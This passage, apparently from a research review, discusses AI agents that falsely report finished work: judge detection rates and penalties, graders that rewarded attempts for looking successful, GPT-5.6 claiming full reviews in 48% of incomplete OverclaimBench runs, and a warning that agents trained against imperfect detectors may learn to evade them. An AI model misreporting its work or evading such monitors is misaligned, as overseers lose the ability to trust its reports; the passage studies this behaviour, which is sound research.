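The success rate and the judges' error rates come from observation, but the checking cost and the admission credit are guesses. The agent's confidence is also a guess, because nobody measured it in these attempts and the success rate is used in its place. If the agent were 95% confident, the penalty under the first judge would have to be above 14, which is higher than that judge's ceiling, so no penalty would work. No penalty would work either if the first judge's detection rate is really 0.08, the low end of the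 interval.

Combining the other judges with a tau2-bench agent is a further guess, because they assessed individual claims in coding reports, whereas Advani's judge assessed whole attempts. Reports in Yang and colleagues' test had about six claims each. If a developer penalized any report that contained a flagged claim, and wrongful flags were independent, FaithDetector would cause about 12% of completely accurate reports to be penalized, and its ceiling would fall from 41 to about 7.

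None of the agents had trained against these judges. Yang and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it, which would lower the detection rate during training. A developer would need to keep measuring that rate on new reports that people have checked.

### Why observation can't identify the reward

These studies observed models after training, so they can't show which training rewards caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Graders may have given high scores to convincing summaries of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so the rewards never had to separate finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favor correct code and responses that sound complete over honest reporting,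 which is harder to measure.

The best evidence about a cause comes from OpenAI, which could see its own training. As Smyth and colleagues recount, the company attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This doesn't show that the change failed, because the benchmark's tasks were long but possible, and nobody tested a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the change.

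Feng and colleagues ran training twenty times with the same reward and got very different admission rates. Researchers therefore can't infer the reward from how often an agent reports honestly, even when they know the training method. To identify a cause, they would have to change the reward and repeat the training several times.

The records also don't show how a penalty would change an agent's behavior, because the log contains the same unchecked "done" whatever the agent's reason for skipping its tests. The agent may have been nearly certain of its work, short of steps, or not in the habit of testing. A penalty might lead the agent to test in the first case and to admit failure in the second. In the third, the agent might need examples of testing before any reward could reinforce it.
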